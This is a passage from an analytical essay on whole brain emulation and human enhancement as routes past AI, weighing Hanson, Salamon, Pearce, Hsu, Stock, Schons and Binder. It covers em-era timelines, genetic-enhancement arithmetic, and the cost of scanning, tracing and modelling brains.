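The risk would be much lower if the same long-lived ems stayed in charge for most of the year. But the calculation shows that arrangements lasting a long time for ems might not last long for the humans who depend on them.

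### Whether brain research would produce AI first

All this depends on ems arriving while AI is still far behind. The most serious difficulty is Bostrom's point that work on emulation could speed up AI. According to AISafety.info, too, brain-inspired AI is likely to come before emulation.

Anna Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Carl Shulman, covers three inputs to brain emulation: computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience. She said that progress in any of them would also speed up brain-like AI. She thought computational neuroscience, which researchers need to interpret the images, was the most likely bottleneck.

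Participants discussed the problem at a two-day workshop that the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation, held after its 2011 conference. In an online discussion of the workshop report, *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, commenters disagreed about the report's claim that brain-inspired AI would probably precede emulation. One objected that a working model of a neuron is only a component, and that getting from neurons to AI might be as hard as getting there from transistors. Another replied that evolution had already adapted neurons for building intelligence, that the brain is a working example of how to connect them, and that researchers will be able to simulate its simpler parts before the whole.

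Which side is right may depend on which technology is finished last. If accurate neuron models came early and scanning were the bottleneck, AI developers would have years to experiment with the models. If the neuron models came last, after scanners and computers were ready, a complete emulation might follow so quickly that AI developers had little time to use the models. Salamon's guess about the bottleneck therefore slightly supports Hanson's view, although developers could also learn something from the scans alone.

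Hanson doubts that AI researchers would learn very much from finished brain emulations. On Overcoming Bias he compares the brain to "spaghetti code", a program so tangled that other programmers can hardly learn anything from reading it. Partial scans would presumably teach AI researchers even less.

But AI developers might not need to understand what they borrow from the brain. Hanson argues that people can copy a brain without understanding it, and the same should be true of part of a brain. A company might copy the tissue that recognises objects and sell the copy as a component, or train a neural network to reproduce recorded brain activity, much as language models learn to reproduce text. Partial copies would then have commercial uses well before a whole person could be emulated. Hanson's argument requires that a whole brain can be copied but that copies of its parts are not very useful.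 That is possible, since the brain's abilities may depend on all its parts working together, but it is a strong assumption.

For similar reasons, some people who preferred emulation did not want to hurry it. Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reports that the vast majority of people informally polled at a 2009 workshop thought emulation would be a safer way to reach AGI. The 2011 group put the chance of a good outcome at only about 14% if AI built from scratch came first, but it still advised against accelerating emulation technology, mainly because this would probably bring machine superintelligence sooner.

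AI might also arrive first without help from brain research, as the progress of language models suggests, so slowing neuroscience would not necessarily improve emulation's chances.

### How long an era of ems would last

Hanson has always accepted that the em era would end. In 1994 he expected it to last until AI became cheap enough to compete, or until people learned to redesign brains substantially. The most common complaint he has heard from people who find his book too tame is that AI would appear a few hours after the first ems, so the em era would hardly be worth studying.

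He replies that, at past rates of progress, AI might take another three centuries, during which the world economy would double about twenty times. If ems arrived halfway through, ten doublings would remain. Ems would speed up AI research along with the rest of the economy, so if the economy then doubled every month, AI would arrive ten months after ems.

300 years ÷ 15 years per doubling = 20 doublings

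20 ÷ 2 = 10 doublings, or 10 months

Hanson expects ems to run fast enough to fit a century-long career into one doubling of the economy. If the economy doubled monthly, they would run at about 1,200 times human speed. They would therefore experience at least a thousand years, or ten doublings, before AI caught up. He allows that studying ems might at most double the relative pace of AI research, which would leave five doublings. But he adds that if half of economic growth came from making more ems rather than from new ideas, there would be twenty.

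Caplan's doubts about growth would make the era longer. If the economy doubled every seven and a half years, ten doublings would take 75 years. The starting estimate matters even more. If AI were only fifteen years away at the old pace when ems arrived, then by Hanson's method the em era would last one doubling, or a single month.

Salamon doubts that emulation is a stable stage. She argues that if human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can do it faster. She also sees a possible benefit, which is that ems could have more time to work on safety. If a team of ems ran a thousand times faster than people, a four-year lead, about what the United States had over its nearest rival in building a nuclear bomb, would give them four thousand subjective years. In the discussion of the 2011 workshop, one commenter pointed out that careless AI developers would also get extra time unless the careful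 ones controlled most of the ems.

Hanson addresses an extreme version of the argument, in which a million em researchers replace a thousand average human ones. Each em is a hundred times better than average and runs a million times faster than a human. If progress rose in proportion to effort, it would be a hundred billion times faster, and three centuries of research would take a tenth of a second.

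He replies that adding researchers brings diminishing returns, and that in some measured cases progress grows only with the square root of their number. This alone doesn't answer the objection, because the square root of a hundred billion is about 316,000, so three centuries of research would still take only about eight hours. His point about hardware is stronger. A million minds at a million times human speed need as much hardware as a trillion at normal speed. An economy with a billion human-speed ems would have to double ten times to support a trillion, and would then have to devote all its resources to AI research. But this keeps AI from ending the em era early only if AI needs that much effort. If only a few important ideas were missing, a much smaller team might find them early on.

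Ems might not need to build a separate AI, because they could try to improve themselves. Salamon agrees that a brain looks like spaghetti code, but evolution improved brains by trying variations, and ems could do the same with altered brains or different educations. They could copy any variation that worked to every available computer at once. They could also save a copy of a mind at its most productive and restart from it whenever the mind got tired. If the improved minds were better at finding further improvements, ems could start an intelligence explosion of their own.

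Most changes to a brain would probably do harm, and testing a changed mind means giving it time to think and work, so the early rounds of editing could be slow by ems' standards. If editing succeeded, emulation would shape the long-run future more than it does in Hanson's scenario, because the most capable minds would have begun as copies of people. But those minds might not keep human values. Salamon warned that once people start editing ems, the brains "can become inhuman fast".

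## The view that enhanced humans remain the main actors

Salamon was worried about people editing copies of brains on a computer, whereas David Pearce expects people to edit their own brains and direct the future themselves, with AI as a tool. Stephen Hsu and Gregory Stock also give biology a large role. Hsu is a physicist who founded a laboratory for the genetics of cognition at the Chinese company BGI. Stock, whose *Redesigning Humans* Tyler quoted, ran a programme on medicine, technology and society at UCLA.

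Proponents of this view make three claims that need separate arguments: that improved human brains will stay ahead of machines, that people and machines will merge, and that only conscious beings would count as humanity's successors. The first two are predictions that events could refute. The third is a value judgment that does not depend on when AI arrives.

### Whether biology can keep up with computers

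In 2001 the German magazine Focus asked the physicist Stephen Hawking whether intelligent robots or genetically enhanced people were more likely to succeed humankind. Newspapers reported that he wanted people to change their DNA to stay ahead of computers. According to the news report *Physicist Warns Humans About A.I* (2001), he said that "we should follow this road if we want biological systems to remain superior".

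Hawking's original English answer does not contain that sentence. Angelica (2001) obtained the original from him and, in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, blamed the translation into German and back. Hawking gave the same answer the following month in *Roger Highfield talks to Stephen Hawking about life, the universe and everything* (Highfield, 2001). He said that genetic engineering would improve the human race, but that people would have to wait about 18 years to see the effect of each change, while computers doubled their speed and memory every 18 months. Over those 18 years, computer speed and memory would double twelve times, or increase about 4,000-fold.

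Hawking said it was urgent to develop a direct connection between brains and computers, so that machines would add to human intelligence instead of opposing it. He was recommending a merger of humans and machines, and his own numbers are a good argument against trying to compete with machines through genetic enhancement.

Ray Kurzweil had already replied to the garbled version in *Response to Stephen Hawking* (2001), where he called genetic engineering through the birth cycle "absurdly slow". He also rejected gene therapy for adults, and this objection matters more for Pearce's case. He argued that however people changed their DNA, their brains would still signal about 100 million times more slowly than electronic circuits and have no port for downloading what another brain has learned.

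Stock debated Kurzweil in April 2002 at a Palo Alto meeting of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. Kurzweil predicted that by 2030 nanotechnology would routinely connect computers to human brains, and that by 2040 the nonbiological part of a person would be far more powerful than the biological part. Stock thought people would mostly wear their computers. Reason's *What's the purpose of life?* reports that he was unwilling to have brain surgery to install "the moral equivalent of an electronic toaster". He thought joining brains to machines was so complicated that drugs and genetics would do more to change human abilities over the next few decades.

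Stock has been closer to the truth about implants so far. Most people carry a smartphone, while only a small number of patients have a computer implanted in their brain. But genetics hasn't made healthy people noticeably more capable either.

Yudkowsky (2002), who was in the audience, wrote two days later that Stock had also conceded that pure AI would have a tremendous advantage over biology. Stock expected machines to pull so far ahead that they would leave people to their own resources. He thought uploading and brain implants were too hard to be feasible, so people would have only biology left to improve themselves with. Yudkowsky and others objected that much cleverer machines might manage what is too hard for humans, especially as Stock expected those machines to want to help. Yudkowsky favoured the machine side but still thought Kurzweil had lost the debate, so he probably had little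 reason to exaggerate Stock's concession. If Yudkowsky's account is right, Stock was predicting what would happen to humans once they were no longer the main actors.

Stock makes a better case that enhancement will happen at all. In *The Last Human*, an excerpt from his book, he argues that nobody has to set out to redesign humanity, because fertility doctors learn to handle embryos and gene therapists learn to insert genes while treating patients whom almost everyone wants treated (Stock 2002). He judges future demand by what people already did. Cyclists took the banned hormone erythropoietin, which can raise endurance by 10 to 15%, despite the danger. In 1994, two thirds of the 400,000 cosmetic operations in the United States were on people with family incomes under $50,000.

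Stock put direct changes to the human germline "a decade or two away", and 16 years later He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies. Stock expected an eventual "pseudoextinction", in which humanity leaves descendants too different from us to be called human. All of this could happen without those descendants being in charge of very much, because a technology can spread widely, as cosmetic surgery has, without deciding the course of history.

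### Smarter people and smarter machines

In the 2015 Nautilus article *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, Hsu considered whether AI or genetic modification would have the greater impact in 2050. He answered "yes", refusing to choose between them.

Hsu described AI research as a search through an enormous space of possible programs, few of which would behave intelligently. Evolution searched by brute force, which took billions of years. Human researchers need a shortcut, so they must understand what they are building, and Hsu thought that neural networks were already pushing very bright people to their limits. A researcher might stumble on a design that worked better than she could explain, but he found it hard to imagine systematic improvement without deeper understanding. He also pointed out that a handful of exceptional people, such as Alan Turing and John von Neumann,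 had led the computer revolution.

Better minds would therefore build better machine-learning methods, which would find more of the genetic variants that affect intelligence and so lead to even better minds. Hsu was already using machine learning to predict traits from DNA. He expected his methods to improve suddenly once researchers had data on about a million human genomes.

The trouble with this loop is that its two halves run at very different speeds. Hsu thought embryo editing for intelligence would probably have begun by 2050, so the first edited researchers might start work around 2075. They would make a large difference to AI only if it had stalled by then for lack of human understanding. So far it has not stalled, and developers have improved language models for years without fully understanding them, largely by training bigger networks on more data. AI research could still run into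 a problem that nobody now alive can solve, but AI systems might help to solve it long before the edited children had grown up.

Hsu expected ethical concerns to slow the development of AI. He wrote that rebooting an operating system is harmless, but rebooting a machine with memories and a sense of free will would be another matter. But ethical concerns apply at least as strongly to human embryos, as existing bans on edited pregnancies suggest.

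He calls enhanced humans the drivers of change over the next hundred years, "but perhaps eventually surpassed".

### Where 100 standard deviations comes from

Thousands of places in the genome each have a very small effect on cognitive ability. Hsu estimates, "very roughly", that improving all of them at once could raise ability by 100 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people are spread around the average, and on most IQ tests it is 15 points. On that scale, the result would be an IQ of 1,600, though Hsu says only "over 1,000".

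A simple model shows how such a large number can arise. Suppose that 5,000 places in the genome matter and that everyone has two copies of each, which makes 10,000 chances to inherit a helpful variant. Treat each chance as the toss of a fair coin, and let every helpful variant add the same small amount. The average person has 5,000 helpful variants, and the standard deviation is

√(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50

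Someone with all 10,000 would have 5,000 more than average:

5,000 ÷ 50 = 100 standard deviations

Chance alone never produces anyone like this. In the model, only about one person in a billion is six standard deviations above average, and that person has just 5,300 helpful variants.

The calculation assumes that each variant adds the same amount no matter how many others a person has. Geneticists can test that assumption on living people, nearly all of whom have between 4,700 and 5,300 of the variants in the model. Hsu's estimate extends it to 10,000, far outside that range, where it may not hold.

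Variants may interact, or have side effects that are tolerable when there are few variants and dangerous when there are many. Pearce describes mice that scientists gave extra copies of the gene NR2B. The mice learned better but also seemed more sensitive to pain. A person given the same edit might want a second one to dull the pain, and then perhaps a third to deal with the effects of the second. The model also covers only genetic differences. Upbringing and luck also make ability vary, so the same gain amounts to fewer standard deviations of actual ability. An IQ of 1,000 has no agreed meaning, because testers set the scale by comparing people with one another.

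Hsu's argument doesn't depend on the full gain, though. If genetic effects stopped adding up after a twentieth of the distance, the gain of five standard deviations would still give an IQ of 175, and a generation of such people could change science a great deal. How much of the possible gain anyone could achieve, and how soon, depends on measured genetic effects, which are far smaller.

### Adults who edit their own genomes

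Pearce accepts the objection about waiting for children. In his 2012 essay *The Biointelligence Explosion*, he says that gains from germline engineering would build up over "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years". He expects the explosion to come from somatic editing instead. Living adults, whom he calls biohackers, would change single genes in their own bodies, then clusters, and eventually hundreds of genes. They would grow new neurons from stem cells and reshape their skulls to make room for them. Each improvement would make them better at designing the next, as in Good's argument about machines.

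In Pearce's view, people would edit their genes with the help of "narrow" AI, meaning systems that are good at particular tasks but lack general intelligence. Someone considering an edit would simulate its effects, adjust the design and repeat before changing her own cells. Most users wouldn't have to understand genetics, just as most computer users never write machine code. Pearce calls this relationship symbiosis and expects humans to be the "driving force" of the intelligence explosion.

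He acknowledges that trials of radical enhancement would take decades because humans live so long, that people differ genetically, and that ethics committees would probably reject most proposals. He thinks biohackers would go ahead anyway and that there would be accidents.

People could start editing without permission, but they wouldn't know whether an edit had worked. A woman who changes ten genes and feels cleverer has little idea which change helped, or whether one of them will give her a tumour in twenty years. Simulation could replace a long trial only if it predicted how an edit would alter the thinking of a whole brain, and a model that good would be close to an emulation. Pearce believes that ordinary digital computers cannot emulate a conscious brain, so by his own account they could not run the simulations that biohackers would need most. He suggests that quantum computers might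 eventually test the edits, which makes his plan depend on another immature technology.

Many of the genes that affect intelligence presumably act while the brain is growing, so changing them at the age of thirty might have very little effect.

### Whether a machine without consciousness could compete

Pearce denies that brains and computers do the same kind of work, so for him Kurzweil's comparison of their speeds isn't decisive. When you watch a red ball roll across the floor, different groups of neurons process its colour, shape and motion, yet you see one ball. Explaining how this happens is called the binding problem. Pearce thinks separate neurons couldn't produce a single experience by exchanging signals, just as 1.3 billion Chinese people couldn't become a single mind by talking to each other.

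His own explanation is that the brain uses quantum coherence, in which many particles share one quantum state. Ordinary computers don't work this way, so he predicts that they will never be conscious to any significant degree. If he is right, uploading would also fail, because the copy would have no experiences.

Pearce acknowledges that this is "not a mainstream view". The physicist Max Tegmark estimated that any such large-scale state in a brain would fall apart within 10⁻¹³ seconds. A neuron firing 200 times a second has five milliseconds between signals, which is fifty billion times as long:

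0.005 ÷ 10⁻¹³ = 5 × 10¹⁰

Critics think these states are too brief for any useful computing. Pearce replies that experience may consist of a very rapid series of them.

This part of Pearce's case could hold even if the quantum theory is wrong, because computers might lack consciousness for some other reason. But his prediction that humans will stay in charge also depends on unconscious machines being less capable. He argues that intelligent action requires a unified, real-time model of the world, and that dealing with people requires the ability to simulate their points of view. In his view, people could outwit a machine without those abilities. He grants that the argument "isn't decisive" and recommends staying agnostic about what machines will be able to do.

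Events since 2012 have mostly gone against Pearce on this point. Driverless taxis use conventional computers to track cars and pedestrians in real time. Language models can hold long conversations about what someone believes, wants or fears. If they do this without feeling anything, consciousness isn't necessary for the skill. Pearce may be right that an unconscious system could never know what pain is like, but such a system could still run factories, laboratories and armies.

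### Who would count as a successor

Pearce also cares about consciousness for a reason unrelated to ability. He writes that it is "the only reason anything matters at all". On this view, in a galaxy populated only by intelligent machines that felt nothing, nothing could go well or badly for anyone.

Two people could expect exactly the same events, with AI running the world by 2100 and no AI ever becoming conscious, and still disagree about whether machines will have succeeded humanity. Moravec, who saw intelligent machines as our children, would say they will have, and Kurzweil would more or less agree. According to Reason, Stock asked Kurzweil in 2002 what the purpose of life would be once machines were more creative than people, and Kurzweil replied that whatever outlasted our biology would still be an expression of our civilisation.

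Caring about consciousness doesn't by itself favour biology, since a conscious digital mind would count too. Pearce's conclusion also depends on his claim that digital minds can't be conscious. Someone who cares about consciousness and accepts that claim has a strong reason to want biological people to stay in control, and perhaps to oppose building advanced AI, but no additional reason to expect that biological people will stay in control.

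### What happens if AI does not stay narrow

Pearce's prediction depends on AI that is good enough to redesign a human brain but not good enough to take over the redesigning. That range of ability may be narrow. A system that could plan hundreds of interacting genetic changes, foresee their effects and correct its mistakes would be doing much of a scientist's work. If it could do AI research equally well, it could start improving itself.

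Software would also get many more attempts at improvement. Pearce himself notes that people can copy software without limit and can edit and test it cheaply. After a brain edit, cells have to change and the person has to learn and think for a while before anyone can measure the result. If that took six months and a test of new software took a day, the software would go through about 180 rounds of improvement for every one in the brain.

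People might try to keep up with AI by connecting themselves to machines, as Hawking wanted. Kurzweil thought this was desirable and inevitable, but expected it to keep humans level with AI for only another couple of decades, until about the middle of the century. Following Moravec, he thought a hybrid brain would end up 99.999…% nonbiological. Such a merger would only delay the dominance of machines, unless the small biological part somehow kept control of the rest. Pearce would answer that only the biological part feels anything, which may make it the most valuable part but wouldn't give it any power.

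Biology could still change human lives more than anything else. Edge's *Changes in the Changers* predicts that biohacking will affect human existence most, but that we will stop being "the game changers" soon after computers can simulate an entire human brain in real time. Longer lives and better moods would matter enormously to the people who had them, regardless of who made the larger decisions.

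Humans could also remain in charge if very capable AI reliably did what they asked. But unenhanced people could give the instructions just as well as enhanced people, so enhancement wouldn't be the reason humans stayed in charge. Enhancement could be the deciding factor only if AI stayed limited for several decades, either because it proved harder to build than it now seems or because governments stopped its development.

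## How far away human brain emulation is

Nobody has built a faithful emulation of any animal's nervous system, not even that of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. But researchers broadly agree on the steps that would lead to a human brain emulation, and a few have estimated how long those steps will take and how much they will cost. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Max Schons gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date for the first human brain emulation. Schons is a physician who led the project behind *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

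### From a living brain to a running model

Researchers first record how neurons behave in the living animal. They insert electrodes into the brain, or engineer the neurons to glow when active and film them through a microscope. They use these recordings to build the model and later to test it.

The next steps require a dead brain. Technicians preserve it with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software then follows each neuron's branches from slice to slice and marks its synapses, the junctions where it exchanges signals with other neurons. People correct the software's mistakes, usually splitting one neuron into pieces or joining two separate ones. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

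A newer method, expansion microscopy, enlarges the brain tissue instead. Researchers soak it in a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies, which swells it to about twenty times its normal width. An ordinary light microscope cannot show details smaller than about 200 nanometres, but in the swollen tissue that corresponds to only 10 nanometres of the original brain. Coloured labels can also show which proteins a synapse contains, which electron microscope images reveal very little about.

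Modellers then write an equation for each neuron, with adjustable numbers for properties such as the strength of each synapse and how quickly the neuron recovers after firing. They choose numbers that make the model neurons behave like the recorded ones, and run all the equations together. To validate the model, they check whether it predicts brain activity they did not use to build it, and whether a simulated body under its control behaves like the animal. If it fails, they have to look for what they left out. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the field has no standard test that an emulation must pass.

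### What researchers have done from worm to human

Schons and Zanichelli and colleagues describe very different levels of progress in different animals:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | All of it, in ten worms | About half the neurons, for a few minutes | Whole nervous system, with a few behaviours |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | All of it, in at least two adults | Part of the brain | Whole brain, with realistic activity in a few circuits |
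| Mouse | 70 million | About a cubic millimetre, not fully corrected | Up to a million neurons | Small regions, such as 50,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Tiny samples | Small groups of neurons | Every neuron, but greatly simplified and with mostly guessed wiring |

Critics of emulation often cite the worm. Scientists published its wiring in 1986, and a single chip of that decade could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times more than a worm has. Forty years later, no model does everything a worm does. Schons replies that small animals can be very hard to measure. A crawling worm swings its head and twists into shapes that no tracking software can follow, so researchers have recorded less than a third of its neurons while it moves freely. This explains the delay fairly well, but it also means a connectome is less useful on its own than it might seem. For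 decades researchers had the wiring diagram and enough computing power, but they didn't know what numbers to put in the equations.

Attempts to model the fly's brain have gone better. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, published a model that used the wiring of all 140,000 neurons. When the researchers sent simulated sugar signals to the model's taste neurons, activity spread through the network much as it does in a real fly that is about to feed. But they had silenced most of the virtual brain to stop it interfering, and the model could not fly, court a mate or learn.

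*The Promise and the Paradox* (2026), a web page about digital life after death, lists as established fact the much stronger claim that in March 2026 a company called Eon Systems achieved the first whole-brain emulation controlling a simulated body. To count as an emulation, the model would have to produce a fly's behavior through the same internal processes as a real fly. Realistic movement on a screen is weak evidence of that, because the software that simulates the body may supply much of the coordination. A better test would be to silence the same neurons in the model and in living flies, and see whether both change in the same way.

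*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo on the online forum LessWrong, still describes emulating a whole fly as out of reach. Its author posts as djbinder and appears to be Damon Binder, a physicist by training who studies biological risks at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving.

Larval zebrafish may be the best animals to try emulating next. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one young fish as it performed behavioural tasks, then scanned its brain. Modellers usually have to combine one animal's wiring with another animal's activity, so they can't tell whether a mismatch between the model and the recorded activity comes from an error in the model or a difference between the animals. The zebrafish data avoid this problem. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and the team expected to finish the connectome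 in 2026.

Recording becomes much harder in larger brains, where most neurons are too deep for a microscope to see. The best optical methods can follow about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, which comes to 20 million measurements a second. Schons assumes that a complete recording would measure every neuron 200 times a second:

mouse: 70 million × 200 = 14 billion measurements a second

human: 86 billion × 200 = 17.2 trillion measurements a second

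The best current methods therefore fall short by a factor of 700 for a mouse and 860,000 for a human. They also involve surgery and genetic changes to the neurons, which few healthy volunteers would accept. Schons thinks modellers will have to infer what most neurons in a large brain do from their connections and proteins alone. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

Researchers at Fudan University in China have already simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain. Their 2024 model ran on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of the brain's speed. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain. The scan was far too coarse to show individual cells, and each simulated neuron had only a fifth to a tenth as many synapses as a real one has. The project shows that computers are getting close to the necessary size, but it provides very little evidence on whether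 anyone can copy a person, because the model lacked nearly all the information that makes one brain different from another.

### How long a human scan would take

A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres. If each point in the image is a cube 10 nanometres wide, the whole brain contains 5 × 10¹⁷ points. Binder says that the best electron microscopes capture up to 200 million points a second, so one microscope would need

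5 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (2 × 10⁸) = 2.5 billion seconds, or about 80 years

Twenty microscopes could do the job in four years. A human brain is 2,400 times larger:

80 × 2,400 ≈ 190,000 microscope-years

Binder's figure for scanning a mouse brain in this way with twenty microscopes seems to be a projection, although Binder writes as though the scan had already been done. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that twenty microscopes would need about five years, and an American government programme aims to scan only a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. The human figure is still a reasonable rough guide. Binder puts the cost at around $100 billion with present equipment.

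Expansion microscopy looks even slower at first. In the best demonstration so far, a standard microscope took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, a rate that implies about 900,000 microscope-years for a human brain. But other light microscopes collect image points 56 times faster:

900,000 ÷ 56 ≈ 16,000 microscope-years

Those instruments cost up to $250,000 each, so 16,000 of them would cost about $4 billion and could finish in a year. But they do not yet have the necessary resolution, so the calculation assumes an improvement that nobody has demonstrated. The laboratory would also have to cut the brain into 1.2 million blocks and treat each one chemically, which Binder thinks would take 1,000 to 2,000 workers a year, roughly the scale of a single factory.

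Tracing the neurons could cost far more than taking the pictures. In one cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the software's errors. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours, or the full-time work of 150 million people for a year. In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a program that cuts this labour about eightyfold by rejecting reconstructions that don't look like real neurons. Even so, a human brain would take nearly two million people a year, so the software has to become almost fully automatic.

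The same eightyfold saving may already be enough for a mouse. The Wellcome Trust estimated that correcting a mouse connectome by hand would cost $7–21 billion. The saving would reduce that to roughly $90–260 million, which helps explain why Schons, who thought emulation was absurd in 2023, now sees a way to map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. Elsewhere in the essay, he puts the cost of the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions. The non-profit E11 Bio is trying another method, in which each neuron makes its own combination of proteins and shows up in a distinct colour. Software could then recognise two distant branches as parts of the same cell.

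### Why learning is harder to copy than wiring

A perfect scan would record a brain's state at the moment of death. To run that scan as an emulation, researchers also need to work out the rules by which neurons compute and change, a step called functionalization. Binder groups these rules by timescale. Within milliseconds, a neuron adds up its incoming signals and either fires or stays silent, and scientists have been testing equations for this for decades. Over minutes and hours, synapses grow stronger or weaker. Over days and weeks, neurons form new synapses and lose old ones. Scientists know less about the slower changes, which involve more complicated chemistry and matter most for learning.

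Wiring is easier to study than learning because it doesn't change in a preserved brain, so one good set of images is enough. To observe learning, a researcher would have to examine the same synapse before and after it changed, but the methods that show a synapse in enough detail destroy it. Neurons in a laboratory dish are easier to observe repeatedly, though they may not learn as they would in a brain.

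Binder suggests replacing the missing observations with a very large number of experiments. In each, a laboratory would grow a human neuron of a known type, stimulate it in a particular way, wait, and then destroy it to read its chemical state. He estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and that a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, which is more than his estimate for the scan.

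The number of measurements needed depends on how much the rules governing neurons vary. The human brain has somewhere between 100 and 1,000 types of neuron. If each type follows its own rules regardless of its neighbours, a million measurements might be enough, which is a thousand for each of a thousand types. If the rules vary a lot with circumstances, researchers might need a hundred million or more. Nobody has tried to work out the full rules for even one type. Binder also says that the AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed costs, so these figures are much less certain than the scanning arithmetic. The measurements might only have to be paid for once, because Binder thinks people differ mostly in their wiring and much less in their rules.

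Most existing models leave out learning and keep every synapse at a fixed strength. If a company scanned a retired teacher's brain and ran it this way, and everything else worked, the model might recognise her daughter and answer a question, because the necessary connections were already there. Ten minutes later, it might have no memory of the conversation. The teacher herself would have remembered it and perhaps changed her mind about something, so the model would already differ from the person she would have been, and each new experience would add to the difference. Binder thinks an emulation that can't learn might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but no longer. It would be useless for most of the jobs Hanson has in mind, because workers have to learn on the job.

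Rules that were only slightly wrong would cause different problems. Antidepressants change how people process emotions, and lack of sleep makes it harder to form memories. By analogy, Binder expects an emulation with slightly wrong rules to resemble someone who has taken a drug for years. The emulated person would be recognisable, but would learn differently and might have a different personality.

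He is more optimistic about the fast signals, because people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. But benzodiazepines, the sedatives he cites as interfering with memory, also act on the fast signals between neurons and make people drowsy within an hour. A small chemical error might therefore disturb an emulation's thinking straight away.

### Whether wiring and computation are enough

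The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, in *Everything and More* (2022), argues that brain chemistry creates a deeper problem, because even people who copy a brain without understanding it have to know which parts to copy. Mandelbaum doubts that the connectome is enough. Even in the worm, chemicals called neuromodulators act on every neuron and synapse, and can switch whole circuits on or off. Drugs can put people to sleep or make them hallucinate, probably without altering any connections.

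Mandelbaum sees two possibilities if the chemistry matters. The mind may depend on what the chemicals do, in which case an emulation has to include them and would require much more information. If every molecule mattered, he thinks the project would be unfeasible even in the medium to far term. Alternatively, consciousness may depend on the biological material itself, as Ned Block believes, in which case no computer program could be conscious.

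One of Block's arguments relies on an experiment in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. If the experimenter then points to any one row, they can name three or four of its letters. If the experimenter asks for all twelve, they still name only three or four. Block concludes that they consciously saw every letter but could report only a few. If so, being conscious of something is different from having it available for speech and reasoning, contrary to some theories. Mandelbaum claims only that Block's biological theory is one of the few serious theories available, not that it is true.

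He adds that unconscious uploads might be useless as workers. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an upload without feelings might have no desires and no reason to do anything. It might not even have beliefs, if beliefs have to combine with desires to produce action. Such uploads would be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to control.

The best reply to the first possibility is that even if chemistry matters, an emulation may not need to track every molecule. An anaesthetist can predict fairly well how a drug will affect a patient from its concentration in the blood. Similarly, an emulation might record how much of each neuromodulator is present in each part of the brain and which synapses respond to it. Zanichelli and colleagues list molecular information among the likely requirements, and say that only experiments can show how much detail is necessary. For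 example, researchers could leave one chemical out of a model fly and see whether its behaviour became less realistic. Mandelbaum has a strong case against relying on the wiring diagram alone, but most people working on emulation no longer propose to do that.

His objection could still make emulation much more expensive. Schons admits that modellers might need hundreds of molecular labels. According to Binder, expansion microscopy can show four to six labels in one round of imaging, and the cost rises in proportion to the number of rounds. At five labels per round, a hundred labels would take twenty rounds, and the $4 billion scan would cost about $80 billion.

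The argument about motivation is weaker. An accurate emulation would copy the processes that made the original person look for food, and they would have the same effects on the rest of the model. If the emulation felt nothing, philosophers might refuse to call those processes desires, but it would still look for simulated food. To show otherwise, Mandelbaum would need to explain how feelings affect behaviour in a way that no copy of the brain's causes and effects could reproduce. An employer could therefore use emulations without knowing whether they were conscious, but the question would still matter to anyone who hoped to survive by uploading.

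### When a human emulation might arrive

Schons thinks an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish, could exist within three to eight years if funders spent about $100 million. If that worked, the first convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

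He calls these figures optimistic and gives them very wide margins. The costs could easily be ten times higher, a mouse emulation could take another ten years, and a human one another 20 to 50. A human emulation might therefore arrive between the late 2040s and the late 2090s, if the small-animal emulations go well first.

The human budget also looks low beside some of Schons's other numbers. By simple extrapolation from the mouse, he puts the first human connectome alone at about $100 billion. His lower figure for the whole emulation presumably assumes that mapping will get much cheaper. It cost about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm and costs roughly $100 in recent work on small animals, a 165-fold fall in almost forty years. To map a human brain for less than $10 billion, the cost would have to fall to about ten cents:

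86 billion × $0.10 = $8.6 billion

That is another thousandfold reduction, which would take about fifty years at the same average pace. Progress may well be faster from now on, since PATHFINDER alone removed most of the human labour from one step. But achieving this by the late 2040s would require several more advances of that size within about twenty years.

Schons expects AI to help a great deal with some steps, but doubts that it will speed up the whole process as much. Preserving and expanding tissue takes time regardless of the software, and one failed step can delay all the later ones. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so a large increase in funding could bring the dates forward. Binder agrees but does not expect it to happen before AGI. He basically accepts Schons's estimate, though his memo's summary gives the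 mid-2040s as the earliest date, slightly sooner than Schons does.

In 2014, Anders Sandberg made a more cautious forecast using a Monte Carlo model, which repeats a calculation many times with different guesses for the uncertain quantities and counts how often each result occurs. Mandelbaum reports that the model gave a 50% chance of whole brain emulation by 2064. Its inputs are out of date because they predate the first map of an adult fly's brain and the introduction of expansion microscopy. Still, the forecast does not really conflict with Schons's estimate. Sandberg's date is a median, whereas Schons's is what he expects if things go well, and 2064 falls comfortably within Schons's range.

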